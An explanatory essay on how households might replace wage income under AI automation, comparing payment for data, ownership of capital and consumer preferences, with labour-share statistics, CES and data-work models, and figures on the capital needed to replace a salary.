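# Staying economically relevant without work after AI: people as sources of data, owners of capital and holders of preferences

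## How work gives people income, bargaining power and a say in what is made

Most households in a modern economy live on pay. If AI systems came to do most paid work, those households would need something else to live on, and economists and AI researchers have proposed three main candidates. People might sell the data from which AI systems learn. They might own the machines, or shares in the firms that run them, and live on the return. Or they might keep their place in the economy because firms and AI systems would still have to find out what people prefer and provide it. Writers on the subject often reason from an extreme case, full automation, in which machines can do every productive task without human labour. Nobody knows whether or when that will happen. To judge the three candidates, one first has to know how work now gives people bargaining power and a say in what is made, as well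 as income.

### Who earns the national income, and who spends it

National income splits into a labour share, paid to workers as wages, salaries and benefits, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, land, buildings and firms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the American labour share at around 60 per cent, which leaves about 40 per cent for capital, and calls the labour share remarkably stable for over a century. Across the developed world, the capital share has moved between 20 and 40 per cent, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell's essay on inequality after automation.

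The newest official figures for labour are lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the Bureau's preliminary third-quarter figure as 53.0 per cent, also described as a record low, so the Bureau has presumably revised the second-quarter figure upwards. The same series stood at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960, according to Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. A separate Commerce Department measure puts workers' pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, down from a peak of about 58 per cent in 1970, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting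 the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*.

Much of the gap between 53 and 49.6 per cent comes from what the two figures cover. The Bureau's series covers nonfarm business, about 76 per cent of GDP, and leaves out government, nonprofits and households. It also assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. The Commerce figure covers the whole economy but counts only pay and benefits, so it leaves a self-employed plumber's profits out of labour's share. Sixty-forty is a fair round number for the long run, but the American split in late 2026 is closer to even.

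Kulveit and colleagues put household spending at around 70 per cent of US GDP. It was still over two thirds in the third quarter of 2026, according to HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026), a Japanese report on the Commerce Department's revised figures. Most of what the economy makes is therefore for households, which can buy it mainly because somebody in them has a job. The link between jobs and spending is already weaker among high-income households. The same report attributes the quarter's growth in spending mainly to these households, whose wealth had risen with the stock market.

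### Three things a job supplies

Most obviously, work gives people income. A substitute for work has to pay most people enough to live on, and keep paying them.

Bargaining power is the ability to win better terms by withholding something the other side needs. Workers can withhold their labour together, by striking, or one at a time, by quitting, as 3.4 million Americans did in September 2026 on the figures in The Tribune. Governments need workers as well, because they tax wages and the things that wages buy, and a government that lives on those taxes has a reason to keep the taxpayers healthy, educated and tolerably content. (Kulveit and colleagues build a much wider argument on this, that institutions serve people because they need them.)

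Being needed does not guarantee good terms, though. According to the article in Hindustan Times, American output per hour has risen 66 per cent since the end of 2000, while inflation-adjusted hourly pay has risen 25 per cent, although part of the gap arises because the two series use different measures of inflation. Firms needed their workers throughout those years, but economists usually explain the gap by pointing out that firms could increasingly turn to machines or foreign suppliers, a few very productive companies took a growing part of the market, and unions lost members. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute attributes the recent fall in workers' income as a share of GDP mainly to their lack of leverage to bid up wages. Bargaining power therefore depends on how cheaply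 the other side can do without you and on whether people in your position can act together.

The third thing is influence over what the economy makes. People exercise some of this influence on purpose when they boycott companies, buy in line with their values, give to causes, or refuse to work in industries they dislike. A firm that nobody will work for cannot operate. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that most of the influence is unintentional and comes through what economists call revealed preference.

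A revealed preference is what a person seems to want, judging by their choices. A stated preference is what the person says they want. A commuter who tells a survey that she would love to cycle to work but drives every day has a stated preference for cycling and a revealed preference for driving. Markets respond almost entirely to revealed preferences. When enough people buy oat milk, shops stock more of it and processors build plants to make it, without anyone surveying the public. This mechanism has two limits that matter once wages are in doubt. First, influence depends on spending, so someone with ten times the budget has roughly ten times the influence, and someone with no money reveals no preference that a seller can act on. Second, people can choose only among the products and prices available, so their choices are an imperfect guide to what they would have wanted with better options.

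Work usually gives people income, bargaining power and a say in what is made all at once, but it is possible to have some of these without the others. A dock crew on strike has a great deal of bargaining power but, for the moment, no income. A retired teacher on a state pension has an income and slightly influences what is made through what she buys, but she cannot strike. Replacing everyone's wages with a monthly payment might leave the whole population in the teacher's position, and whether that would be acceptable depends on how much one values bargaining power. Data, capital and preferences therefore each need to be assessed separately as sources of income, bargaining power and a say in what is made.

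### When more machines raise wages, and when they do not

The number of machines has grown for two centuries without making workers poorer. The standard explanation is that capital and labour have been gross complements, meaning that adding more of one lowers its share of income because each extra unit is less useful without more of the other. Trammell gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there are too few workers to swing them, while the workers' labour gains value. Two inputs are gross substitutes if adding more of one raises its share.

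Economists often write this down with the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Y is output, K the quantity of capital and L the quantity of labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily production leans on capital. The elasticity σ measures how readily producers swap one input for the other: if wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of using capital, firms raise the ratio of capital to labour by σ per cent. In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit brings. For capital this is aK^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ). Multiplying by K and dividing by Y gives capital's share of income:

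capital share = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]

A larger K shrinks this fraction if σ is below 1, where ρ is negative, and raises it if σ is above 1, where ρ is positive. If σ is exactly 1, the fraction is a regardless of K.

If a = 0.5 and there is one unit each of capital and labour, output is 1, and capital owners and workers each get half. In this example, capital then rises tenfold while the number of workers stays the same.

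| Case | Output | Capital share | Total wages | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (K = 1) | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| K = 10, σ = 0.5 | 1.82 | 9% | 1.65 | 0.17 |
| K = 10, σ = 1 | 3.16 | 50% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| K = 10, σ = 2 | 4.33 | 76% | 1.04 | 3.29 |
| K = 10, perfect substitutes | 5.50 | 91% | 0.50 | 5.00 |

With σ = 0.5 the owners have ten times as much capital and earn a third of what they earned before, while wages more than triple. With σ = 2 the capital share climbs to about 76 per cent. Wages still double in that case, because the economy has grown more than fourfold, so a collapsing labour share is compatible with workers getting richer in absolute terms. Only in the limiting case, where a machine is worth a fixed number of workers at every task, do wages stay where they were. (The formula leaves out bargaining altogether, since it pays everyone their marginal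 product. Actual pay can sit above or below that.)

Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. The finding that capital is not highly substitutable for labour held up well for the United States, which suggests that the upper part of the table describes the real economy. It also means that capital accumulation alone should have been raising labour's share, so the share's long decline in America must have other causes. These could include the trade, market-concentration and union effects already mentioned, or technology that shifts tasks from people to machines and so raises the value of *a*.

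AI might move the economy down the table. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as both capital and "synthetic labor", because firms build and own it like equipment but use it to do what staff used to do. The income it generates goes to its owner and so counts towards the capital share, which Trammell expects to approach one eventually. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds a similar limit with a different model, in which output becomes a simple sum of the contributions of computers and people, much like the bottom row. People in that model still earn wages, which are on average higher than before AI but at most equal to the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. But computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not, so the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo states that the model assumes computers can do all valuable work and computing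 power will grow without bound.

### How far automation has gone by late 2026

The American labour market at the end of 2026 was far from meeting those premises. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain, but that unemployment was 4 per cent. According to The Tribune, output in the third quarter grew at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent while hours worked grew by 0.1 per cent, and layoffs in September were little changed. So firms are producing more with the same amount of labour, but they still need that labour. It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) listed early effects of AI as one of several possible causes of the same pattern in the second quarter, along with general efficiency gains and better allocation of workers.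 Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics, quoted in Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence*, has speculated that AI is holding down pay, because raises in goods and service industries have diverged. A fall in the number of foreign-born workers would also slow job growth, with or without AI. UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), a summary of a Fortune article, gives an estimate that this number has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025. It also relays a projection from Goldman Sachs analysts that AI could displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs over the period of its adoption while creating some new ones, a large disruption that would still leave the great majority of jobs in place.

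### Where the substitutes shade into work

The three substitutes for labour overlap with it. Someone who grades an AI system's answers for an hourly fee is supplying data, but is also doing a job that a better machine might take. A restaurant that hires waiters because its customers like to deal with a person is responding to a preference, and the waiters still earn wages. Capital also overlaps with labour, because most people who own any saved it out of their pay, and because deciding where to invest is itself work.

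Restrepo considers therapists, whose human touch might seem impossible to copy. He argues that enough computing power could make up for the lack of it, and asks whether a patient would insist on a human when the alternative is a system that knows her perfectly and is available at any hour. That system might cost too much to be worth running, in which case the therapist would keep the job, at a wage below what the system would cost. The argument is persuasive if patients want what therapy does for them, but weaker if some want another person in the room for its own sake, which computing power can't provide.

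One way to distinguish pay for work from other income is to ask whether the payment would continue if machines could do the same activity equally well. A dividend would continue, and the waiters' wages might too, if customers really do want people to serve them. A rater whose judgements a machine can reproduce is in the same position as any other worker, but a person whose tastes or medical history the machine still has to learn may have something left to sell.

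## The view that people can be paid for their data

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that internet companies should pay the people they learn from. He was worried about the middle class. A hostile review in the magazine *Reason* cites his example of Kodak, which once employed 140,000 people. Large online firms need far fewer staff, but they depend on users, who supply photographs, posts and clicks in return for a free service.

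*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), a short paper by Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Lanier and Glen Weyl, gave the idea an economic basis. Weyl also made the case that year with the law professor Eric Posner in *Radical Markets*, where they blame inequality and stagnation partly on missing markets. Their proposal, data as labour, is that firms should pay people for the data they generate, as they pay workers.

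The proposal is about status as well as money. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues oppose a response to automation in which firms own the data, and people who lose their jobs to AI live on a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) and look for self-respect in leisure. They favour one in which producing data is a job that people take pride in, and machine learning is one more technology that makes labour productive.

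### Why a valuable input costs nothing

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues begin with how users came to give their data away. Early internet firms had plenty of venture capital and sought users before they had a way to make money, while a culture of free information among programmers taught people to expect free services. Google and then Facebook made their money from advertising, which they targeted with user data. Users got used to handing over their data, and they kept doing so after machine learning had made it useful for much else. Firms treat this data as exhaust, a by-product of consumption that belongs to whoever collects it.

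A few large platforms, which Lanier calls "siren servers", have an incentive to keep the price of data at zero. Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. Such a buyer limits its purchases because buying more would mean paying every supplier more. How far it can push the price down depends on the elasticity of supply ε, the percentage by which supply rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. A profit-maximising monopsonist pays the fraction ε/(1+ε) of what the last unit is worth to it, which is 80 per cent if ε is 4 and about 9 per cent if ε is 0.1.

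The evidence in the 2018 paper points towards the low end. Dube and colleagues randomly varied pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and found elasticities well below 1. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues got even lower early estimates from a Microsoft programme that rewards Bing searches with loyalty points.

These results support the claim that firms underpay for data, but give less support to the claim that the world gets too little data as a result. If people hardly respond to pay, paying them properly will not produce much more data. With a supply elasticity of 0.1 at every level of pay, and each unit of data worth the same however much there is, a monopsonist would pay one-eleventh of the competitive price and still collect 79 per cent of the competitive quantity. The Bing study therefore suggests a large transfer from users to platforms but only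 a modest shortage of searches.

The better argument for a shortage is that high-quality data is scarce. The people who know most about a task are usually those who do it, and they have no reason to explain it to a machine for free. Their employers don't want to give away internal records either. AI companies therefore hire strangers with little context to label data, or coax knowledgeable users into helping for nothing, as the language app Duolingo and the reCAPTCHA security test do. Lanier and Balwit (2020), in *Data Dignity*, expect payment to make people more willing and able to improve what is online.

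Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suspected that this was one reason why AI had contributed so little to productivity by 2018. The evidence since then is mixed. Developers have built very capable language models largely from writing they took from the web without paying for it. But they also buy evaluations and corrections from experts, which roughly fits the argument about quality.

### Competition, unions and regulation

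Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues propose three remedies and think all three will have to work together. One is competition. A large firm that relies less on advertising than Google or Facebook could catch up in AI by offering to pay for data. They name Microsoft, where Lanier and Weyl both worked at the time, as a possible beneficiary. They doubt a small company could do this alone, because AI systems benefit so much from large amounts of data.

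A competitive market pays each person only for what their own data add, which may be far less than an equal share of the total value. Suppose a million people's data are together worth $1 billion to a firm, or $1,000 per person. Losing any one person's data might make the firm's system worth only a cent less. Each person would then get a cent, and all of them together would get $10,000. More bidders wouldn't raise the price, because each bidder could do without any particular person's data.

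Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues reply that data may not run into diminishing returns as quickly as this suggests. More data about a single quantity soon stops helping, but a larger and better collection lets a system attempt harder tasks, which may be more valuable. That would increase the value of the collection as a whole, but it would do little to increase the value of one person's data.

This is why there is interest in data unions, which would bargain for many people at once. A union that could withdraw all million people's data would be negotiating over the billion dollars. In *Data As Labor*, Gardels reports that Weyl and Matt Prewitt of RadicalxChange compare people who supply data to industrial workers, who had to organise before they could claim a fair share from factory owners. In the 2018 paper, a platform can reach members' data only through the union, which would make a strike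 easy to enforce. Friends on a social network could press one another not to break the strike. The union could also vouch for the quality of the data and help members earn more.

Giving each person legal ownership of their own data can make matters worse, because when one worker tells a firm about their job, the firm also learns about other workers' jobs. *Labor as Capital* (2025), a draft by Cullen, Li and Li which Harvard Kennedy School quotes, examines workers whose know-how trains their employer's AI. If each worker owns their data, each sale strengthens the firm's bargaining position against the rest, and all of them may end up worse off. If they own it collectively, they share what they know and still benefit from the gains. RadicalxChange's *Data Coalitions and Escrow Agents* describes the same problem as a race to the bottom, in which people who expect someone else to sell anyway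 have a reason to sell first and for less.

Regulation is the remaining remedy. European data protection law already lets people see, withdraw and move data about themselves. Labour law would need more work, since people often generate data while enjoying themselves. Brookings' *Should we treat data as labor?*, a commentary by the same team, leaves open what a "minimum data wage" would mean for such data. In an essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum, Ajunwa considers data that employers gather from their staff to automate the staff's work. Her options are to treat the data as a stake in the automated business, to have workers license it, or to make the firms pay into a fund for a guaranteed income. The stake is closer to ownership than to payment for data, and the fund is closer to a tax.

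### Traces, published works and judgements

Critics have complained that Lanier's examples favour his case. Pelican Crossing (2019), a technology blog, points out that they all involve deliberate effort, such as uploading and tagging photographs, while much of the data firms trade consists of browsing histories, payment records and mouse movements that people leave behind without thinking. In considering whether payments for data could replace wages, it helps to distinguish three kinds of data by why people produce them.

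Traces of behaviour are records of things people do for their own reasons, such as searching, shopping or driving. Almost everybody produces them, so payment would reach almost everybody. But producing them takes no extra effort, and people would go on doing so even if they weren't paid.

The makers of published books, articles, pictures and computer code worked on them, often for a living, and copyright gives them a claim over these works that people do not have over their browsing histories. However, the group who could live on such claims is much smaller, and a writer has usually published the work before any AI company makes an offer.

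Firms already pay for judgements made to order, also called structured human data. These are the ratings, grading criteria, corrections and audits that people make on purpose to train or check AI systems. A radiologist who marks up scans for a developer knows what she is selling and can stop. But her work is still a job, and it may disappear as other jobs do.

### Is producing data labour at all?

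Most people would not call scrolling through a news feed work. Jonker (2025), in *Is Data Labor?*, tries to explain why. If an investment analyst is unwinding with a video game when her spouse calls her to dinner, and she says that she is busy, her spouse can fairly answer that she is only playing. That answer would be absurd if she played for a living and were practising. Jonker argues that people ordinarily think of work as an activity that has a certain priority over others and whose effort deserves pay and recognition. Making data mostly lacks both features. A professor who types a query into a search engine is working for her university, but hardly anyone would say that she is also working for the search company, even though her query helps to train its system.

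Jonker's own reply is that the law protects workers for a different reason, their weak bargaining position. Nearly everyone has to sell their labour, an employer can usually do without one worker more easily than the worker can do without the job, and employment contracts give the employer a lot of discretion. Internet users are in a similar position, since nearly all of them hand over data, a platform loses almost nothing when one of them leaves, and the terms of service let it put the data to new uses later. So the remedies that suit workers, including unions, may also suit users, whether or not we call what they do labour. Kim and Vincent, in *Are We Horses?* (2026), similarly call scrolling and clicking a "thin form of labor" and say that the fairness of the terms matters more than who owns the data.

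The reply is a good argument for protecting users, but it does not show that they would earn much. A union can fix a weak bargaining position that comes from being disorganised, but not one that comes from the other side having little use for what people offer. The objection also does not apply to most of the paid data economy, since nobody doubts that writing a novel or grading fifty legal memos is work.

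### Capability that wears out

*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed argument that people will always be paid for their data, in this case for judgements they make on request. It argues that the need for this work keeps returning, although many people think it will last only until AI systems are good enough. A new version of a model or tool breaks the tests that checked the old one. Customers make requests that nobody foresaw. Organisations change their minds about what counts as a good answer, for example because of a new law or a lower tolerance for risk.

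In the model, a fixed workforce divides itself between data work, L_S, and ordinary production, L_U. Output depends on ordinary labour, on physical capital K and on a stock of AI capability k:

Y = A k^γ K^α L_U^(1−α)

Here A is a constant, α is capital's weight in production, and γ says how much capability matters: if k rises by 1 per cent, output rises by γ per cent. Each year a fraction δ of capability decays, and data workers add η units each:

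next year's k = (1−δ)k + ηL_S

In a steady state the additions just replace the decay, so ηL_S = δk. One more unit of capability raises output by γY/k in the first year. Because the unit decays at rate δ and people discount future income at rate r, it is worth γY/[k(r+δ)] in total. A data worker makes η of these units, and the model assumes that pay equals their value. An ordinary worker earns (1−α)Y/L_U. Workers can switch freely, so the two wages must be equal, and solving for data workers' share of the workforce gives

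s* = γδ / [γδ + (1−α)(r+δ)]

If α = 0.35, r = 0.04, δ = 0.16 and γ = 0.05, the numerator is 0.008 and the denominator is 0.138, so 5.8 per cent of the workforce does data work. The share is above zero whenever capability decays. The efficiency of data workers, η, does not affect the share. If they became twice as productive, the economy would employ just as many of them and have twice the capability.

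| Weight of capability γ | Yearly decay δ | Share of workforce in data work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 5.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 6.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 2.4% |
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 9.0% |

Ansari and colleagues drew the four parameters at random 200,000 times, with γ between 0.02 and 0.08 and δ between 0.08 and 0.25. The average share was 5.85 per cent, and four fifths of the draws gave a share between 3.1 and 8.5 per cent. They summarise this as 5 to 7 per cent and call it conservative, since raising the upper limit of γ to 0.12 would increase the average to about 8 per cent. But they chose the ranges for γ and δ themselves and have not yet measured either. As the table shows, the share depends mostly on γ once there is a fair amount of decay, so the result largely reflects a guess about how much capability adds to output.

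Ansari and colleagues' paper also involves a commercial interest. Its company biographies list Ali Ansari as founder and chief executive of micro1 and Mark Esposito as the firm's chief economist; the other two authors are at Berkeley and Harvard. According to micro1's *Ali Ansari*, the firm supplies human data to leading AI laboratories and has annual revenue running above $200 million. A month before the paper, Ansari (2026), in *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market*, estimated that people would spend about 5 per cent of their working time on such data in the long run. He assumed that a quarter of work time is "actual" work and that a fifth of that happens in a structured form. The commercial interest and the earlier estimate are reasons for caution about the paper's unmeasured inputs, which produce nearly the same figure, though they don't affect its algebra.

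### What the model takes for granted

The equation for capability assumes that only human labour renews it, and the result depends mostly on this assumption. If AI systems do some of the renewal at negligible cost, and M is the fraction of the workforce needed to do the same work by hand, then with the numbers above the human share becomes (0.0615 − M)/1.0615. It falls from 5.8 to 3.0 per cent when M is 0.03, and to zero when M reaches 0.0615, even though capability still decays at 16 per cent a year. Decay therefore means that someone or something must keep renewing capability, but showing that people must do it requires a further argument.

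Ansari offers one in his January post. He says that even when AI systems learn from their own output, humans define the objectives, the rewards and what "good" looks like. This seems right for some of the changes in the model. If a hospital decides to accept fewer false alarms, an AI system can't discover that decision before the hospital has made it. But a committee can make such a decision in an afternoon, and most of the labour is in rewriting the criteria and regrading thousands of cases afterwards. A capable system might well do that labour, and if tax law changes, it could read the new law.

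The model also leaves the other 94 per cent of the workforce in ordinary jobs. Those jobs hold up the data workers' wage, because a firm has to match what they could earn elsewhere. If machines took the ordinary jobs as well, everyone who lost one would be looking for data work, and the wage could fall a long way. *No Last Mile* therefore describes an economy that AI has made more productive but has not automated, and it has little bearing on full automation.

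### Pay, withholding and a say

Lanier and Weyl have suggested that data payments could bring a household of four $20,000 a year. *Paying for Data* (2019), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, responds "tell 'em they're dreaming". It compares data payments with music royalties, where economists still argue about the right price even though property rights are clear and agencies exist to collect the money. At $5,000 a person, payments to some 340 million Americans would total about $1.7 trillion a year. Ansari, who has reason to favour a large estimate, gives a "non-zero probability" to a worldwide market of $1 trillion, which would be about $125 a year for each of eight billion people.

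That trillion would also be shared unequally. Ansari and colleagues expect rare expertise to pay well and simple standardised tasks to pay about what general labour earns on the world market. With the parameters used above, all data workers together would earn γδ/(r+δ), or 4 per cent of output. That would give one worker in seventeen a decent living and leave the rest with no income. In *A Diamond in the Economic Rough*, Newport liked the 2018 paper but doubted whether a whole class of dignified data workers was feasible.

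One person who withholds their data has no effect, and a data union would need a very large and loyal membership. Jonker adds that a union would also need legal backing, such as a right to make firms delete the data and stop using systems trained on it. Authors can refuse to publish, but once they have published, they depend on the courts.

People who make judgements to order can stop work at once, like any employee, but the buyer keeps what they have already made. If every data worker in the model went on strike for a year, 84 per cent of the capability would remain and, with γ = 0.05, output would be less than 1 per cent lower. A strike in ordinary production, by contrast, would halt the economy within days. An individual AI developer in a close race might suffer much more from a data strike than the economy as a whole, and experts in a fast-changing field would have some leverage over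 that developer.

Payment alone also gives suppliers no say in what firms do with the data. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on data labour lists revenue sharing alongside openness about how companies reuse data and channels through which the people who produce it can respond. A well-run union might win those things. Even raters, who seem to have the most direct influence because their marks help determine how an AI system behaves, usually apply criteria that the client has approved. A client who dislikes the marks can change the criteria or hire other raters.

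## The view that owning capital can replace working

Shareholders can receive income without being useful to anyone, whereas someone who grades answers for an AI company depends on the company continuing to want the grades. A share pays the same dividend whether its owner is a surgeon, a child or a retired bus driver. If automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines, people who own enough of the machines should be better off.

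*Capital in the 22nd Century*, written by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025, sets out the economics most fully. Trammell meant it as a warning about inequality, but its argument that capital will earn nearly all income also gives people a reason to own some.

### Why owners have not pulled away so far

The essay starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns. Piketty argued that only wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt this growth. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has become less valuable as the rich have accumulated it.

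As with the hammers, there were too few workers to use it all. He compares the owners of capital to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. If they all dig wells until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less in total.

Two facts support this reading. First, inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour. If robots could already do what workers do, an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1 per cent better as from improving the workers by the same amount, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. Second, the richest economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries. If capital could already produce goods without labour, each advance in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently.

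### What changes once machines replace labour

Wages rose because machines ran short of workers. Under full automation, machines can operate other machines and build new ones, so the shortage never arrives. Economists describe the simplest economy of this kind with the equation

Y = AK

where each unit of capital K produces A units of output, however many units there are. If a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, owners earn a return of A − δ, and an economy that reinvests a fraction s of its output grows at the rate sA − δ. With A = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the return is 20 per cent and growth is 5 per cent, and neither falls as capital accumulates. For comparison, take an economy that still needs workers and in which capital always gets 35 per cent of income. Doubling the number of machines there would cut what each machine earns by 36 per cent.

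The share of income that goes to capital then approaches 100%. As Trammell points out, this can happen without machines taking every job. Each product only needs a machine-made alternative that buyers find reasonably close.

He also says the argument would fail if some important goods still needed human labour. Demand for that labour would soar as everything else got cheap, and labour's share of income could rise. An investor who expects capital to earn nearly everything is therefore assuming that no such goods will remain.

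Restrepo is more specific about which capital earns the income. He defines bottleneck work as work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as energy, logistics or science. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy grows. In his account, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, even if they aren't better than people at every task. If people reserved logistics for themselves while computing power kept doubling, the economy would produce more goods than people could deliver, and it would become profitable to use some of the computers for delivery.

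After that, output grows at the same rate as computing power. If computers also do the science, output grows faster, at g(1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing power grew by 10 per cent a year and β were 2, output would grow by 15 per cent a year.

Restrepo concludes that most income will go to the owners of computing power, but by his own figures this could take decades. He estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that one brain can perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computers' capacity. In the fully automated version of his model, income is divided between workers and the owners of computers in proportion to capacity, so the owners would receive half only after the computers' capacity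 had grown by that factor. At the pace of 1980 to 2007, roughly tenfold every nine years, this would take 35 to 62 years. It could take much less time, because capacity has grown faster since then and better algorithms might match a worker with far fewer operations than a brain performs.

### Who pays for the machines

Somebody has to finance all this equipment, and part of the money now comes from workers' savings. Automation could therefore undermine itself by shrinking the wages out of which people save. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when it stops depending on those savings. Alongside physical capital and human labour, their model has "artificial labour", which does the work of employees but which investors can own and multiply. They define a surplus

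B = s₁Y₁ + s₂Y₂ − T

Here Y₁ is the income from physical capital, Y₂ is the income from artificial labour, and s₁ and s₂ are the fractions of each that owners save. T is the minimum investment needed to maintain the system and keep automation advancing. Breakaway happens when B reaches zero, because owners can then pay for further automation without any savings from wages.

A made-up example shows how early owners could fund continued automation without workers' money. Suppose output is 100, physical capital earns 35, and people and artificial labour share the other 65. Owners save 30 per cent of their income, and continued automation costs 20. If artificial labour earns nothing, owners save only 10.5 and need workers' money to cover the rest. Once artificial labour earns about 32, owners save enough to cover the full 20, although a third of all income still goes to human workers.

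Edhan and Hellman also show that an advance in automation can bring breakaway closer even if it lowers output, provided it shifts enough income from wages to artificial labour. But in their model, more artificial labour lowers total wages only if the elasticity of substitution between people and artificial labour is above 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. With α at 0.35, the threshold is about 2.9. The paper is theoretical, and gives more guidance on what to measure than on when breakaway will come.

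After breakaway, workers who save would lose the little leverage they have as a source of finance. It would also be urgent for anyone hoping to live on capital to have bought some beforehand. The model classifies saving by the type of income it comes from, so a pensioner who reinvests her dividends counts as an owner and carries on as before, while someone with a shrinking wage and no shares has less and less money to buy them with. Trammell similarly expects that a family that squandered its fortune in an automated economy would almost never recover it.

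### Receiving returns and deciding where money goes

Owners of capital receive its returns, and they may also be capital allocators, who decide where it is invested. Often, though, the returns go to one person and someone else makes the decisions. A child with a trust fund receives returns without deciding anything, and a fund manager may allocate billions that belong to other people. Trammell describes an extreme case in which the state owns all the capital and AI entrepreneurs run competing businesses with it. Citizens would receive cash, shop and vote, but would make no decisions about production.

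People might remain allocators even when an AI system gives better investment advice than any human. The best reason to think so is that the advice has to serve some purpose, and the owner supplies it. Trammell expects talent for picking investments to eventually stop mattering, because everyone with the same budget for advice can buy the same advice. People will still differ in how much they save, how long they are willing to wait and how much risk they accept.

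In a series of even-money bets, each with a 60 per cent chance of winning, staking everything every time gives the highest average result but almost certainly ends in ruin. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth, the bettor stakes 20 per cent of her wealth each time, and it grows by about 2 per cent a bet. If she stakes half, it shrinks by about 3 per cent a bet. An AI system can work this out, but it can't tell an owner of capital whether she ought to prefer faster long-run growth or less risk. Similarly, a saver who would rather fund a clinic in her home town than a more profitable data centre isn't making a mistake that better advice would correct.

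However, an owner who wants only the highest long-run growth has nothing left to decide after telling the adviser so. An owner with other aims gives up some growth to pursue them. On Trammell's analysis, if people save at the same rate and have access to the same investments, those who invest roughly by the Kelly rule, which maximizes long-run growth, will almost certainly end up with nearly all the capital. The clinic's backer can keep choosing what to fund, but her share of the world's capital will shrink.

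The law also helps people keep their role as owners. At present an AI system cannot own shares or be sued. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be natural persons. If an automated fund loses its clients' savings, a court needs a person or a company to hold liable, and companies ultimately have human owners. These rules give firms a reason to keep people in charge even where machines have better judgement. But a director can satisfy them by signing whatever the system recommends, and legislatures can change them. The argument that owning capital can replace working therefore depends on whether owners can control their AI managers and whether their property is secure.

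### What it costs to replace a salary

To draw $60,000 a year from capital, a household needs capital equal to $60,000 divided by the rate of return, measured before tax and after inflation. At 4 per cent that is $1.5 million, and at 10 per cent it is $600,000. Most households own much less, which is one reason people are interested in public wealth funds, pools of assets whose returns go to citizens or the state. Trammell thinks interest rates under full automation will probably be many times higher than 5 per cent. At a return of 25 per cent, a household would need $240,000.

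The sum assumes that the household spends its whole return, so its income stays at $60,000 while the economy grows. To keep pace with growth at rate g, the household has to reinvest g out of its rate of return r, so it needs $60,000/(r − g) in capital.

| Return (r) | Growth the household keeps pace with (g) | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | $1.5 million |
| 10% | none | $600,000 |
| 4% | 2% | $3 million |
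| 10% | 8% | $3 million |

When the return on capital rises, a person needs less capital to fund a fixed standard of living, but they need just as much to keep up with a growing economy if growth has risen by as much as the return.

Higher returns also help people who already own shares less than one might expect. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the textbook formula P = D/r, where P is the price of an asset, D its yearly profit and r the interest rate. By this formula, if the interest rate rises from 4 to 10 per cent and profits stay the same, a household whose shares pay $60,000 a year sees their value fall from $1.5 million to $600,000, while its income doesn't change. If profits also double, its income doubles to $120,000, but the shares are worth $1.2 million, a fifth less than before the rise. That loss matters if the household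 had planned to sell shares to live on. Someone with $600,000 in a bank account that tracks the interest rate would gain from the whole rise.

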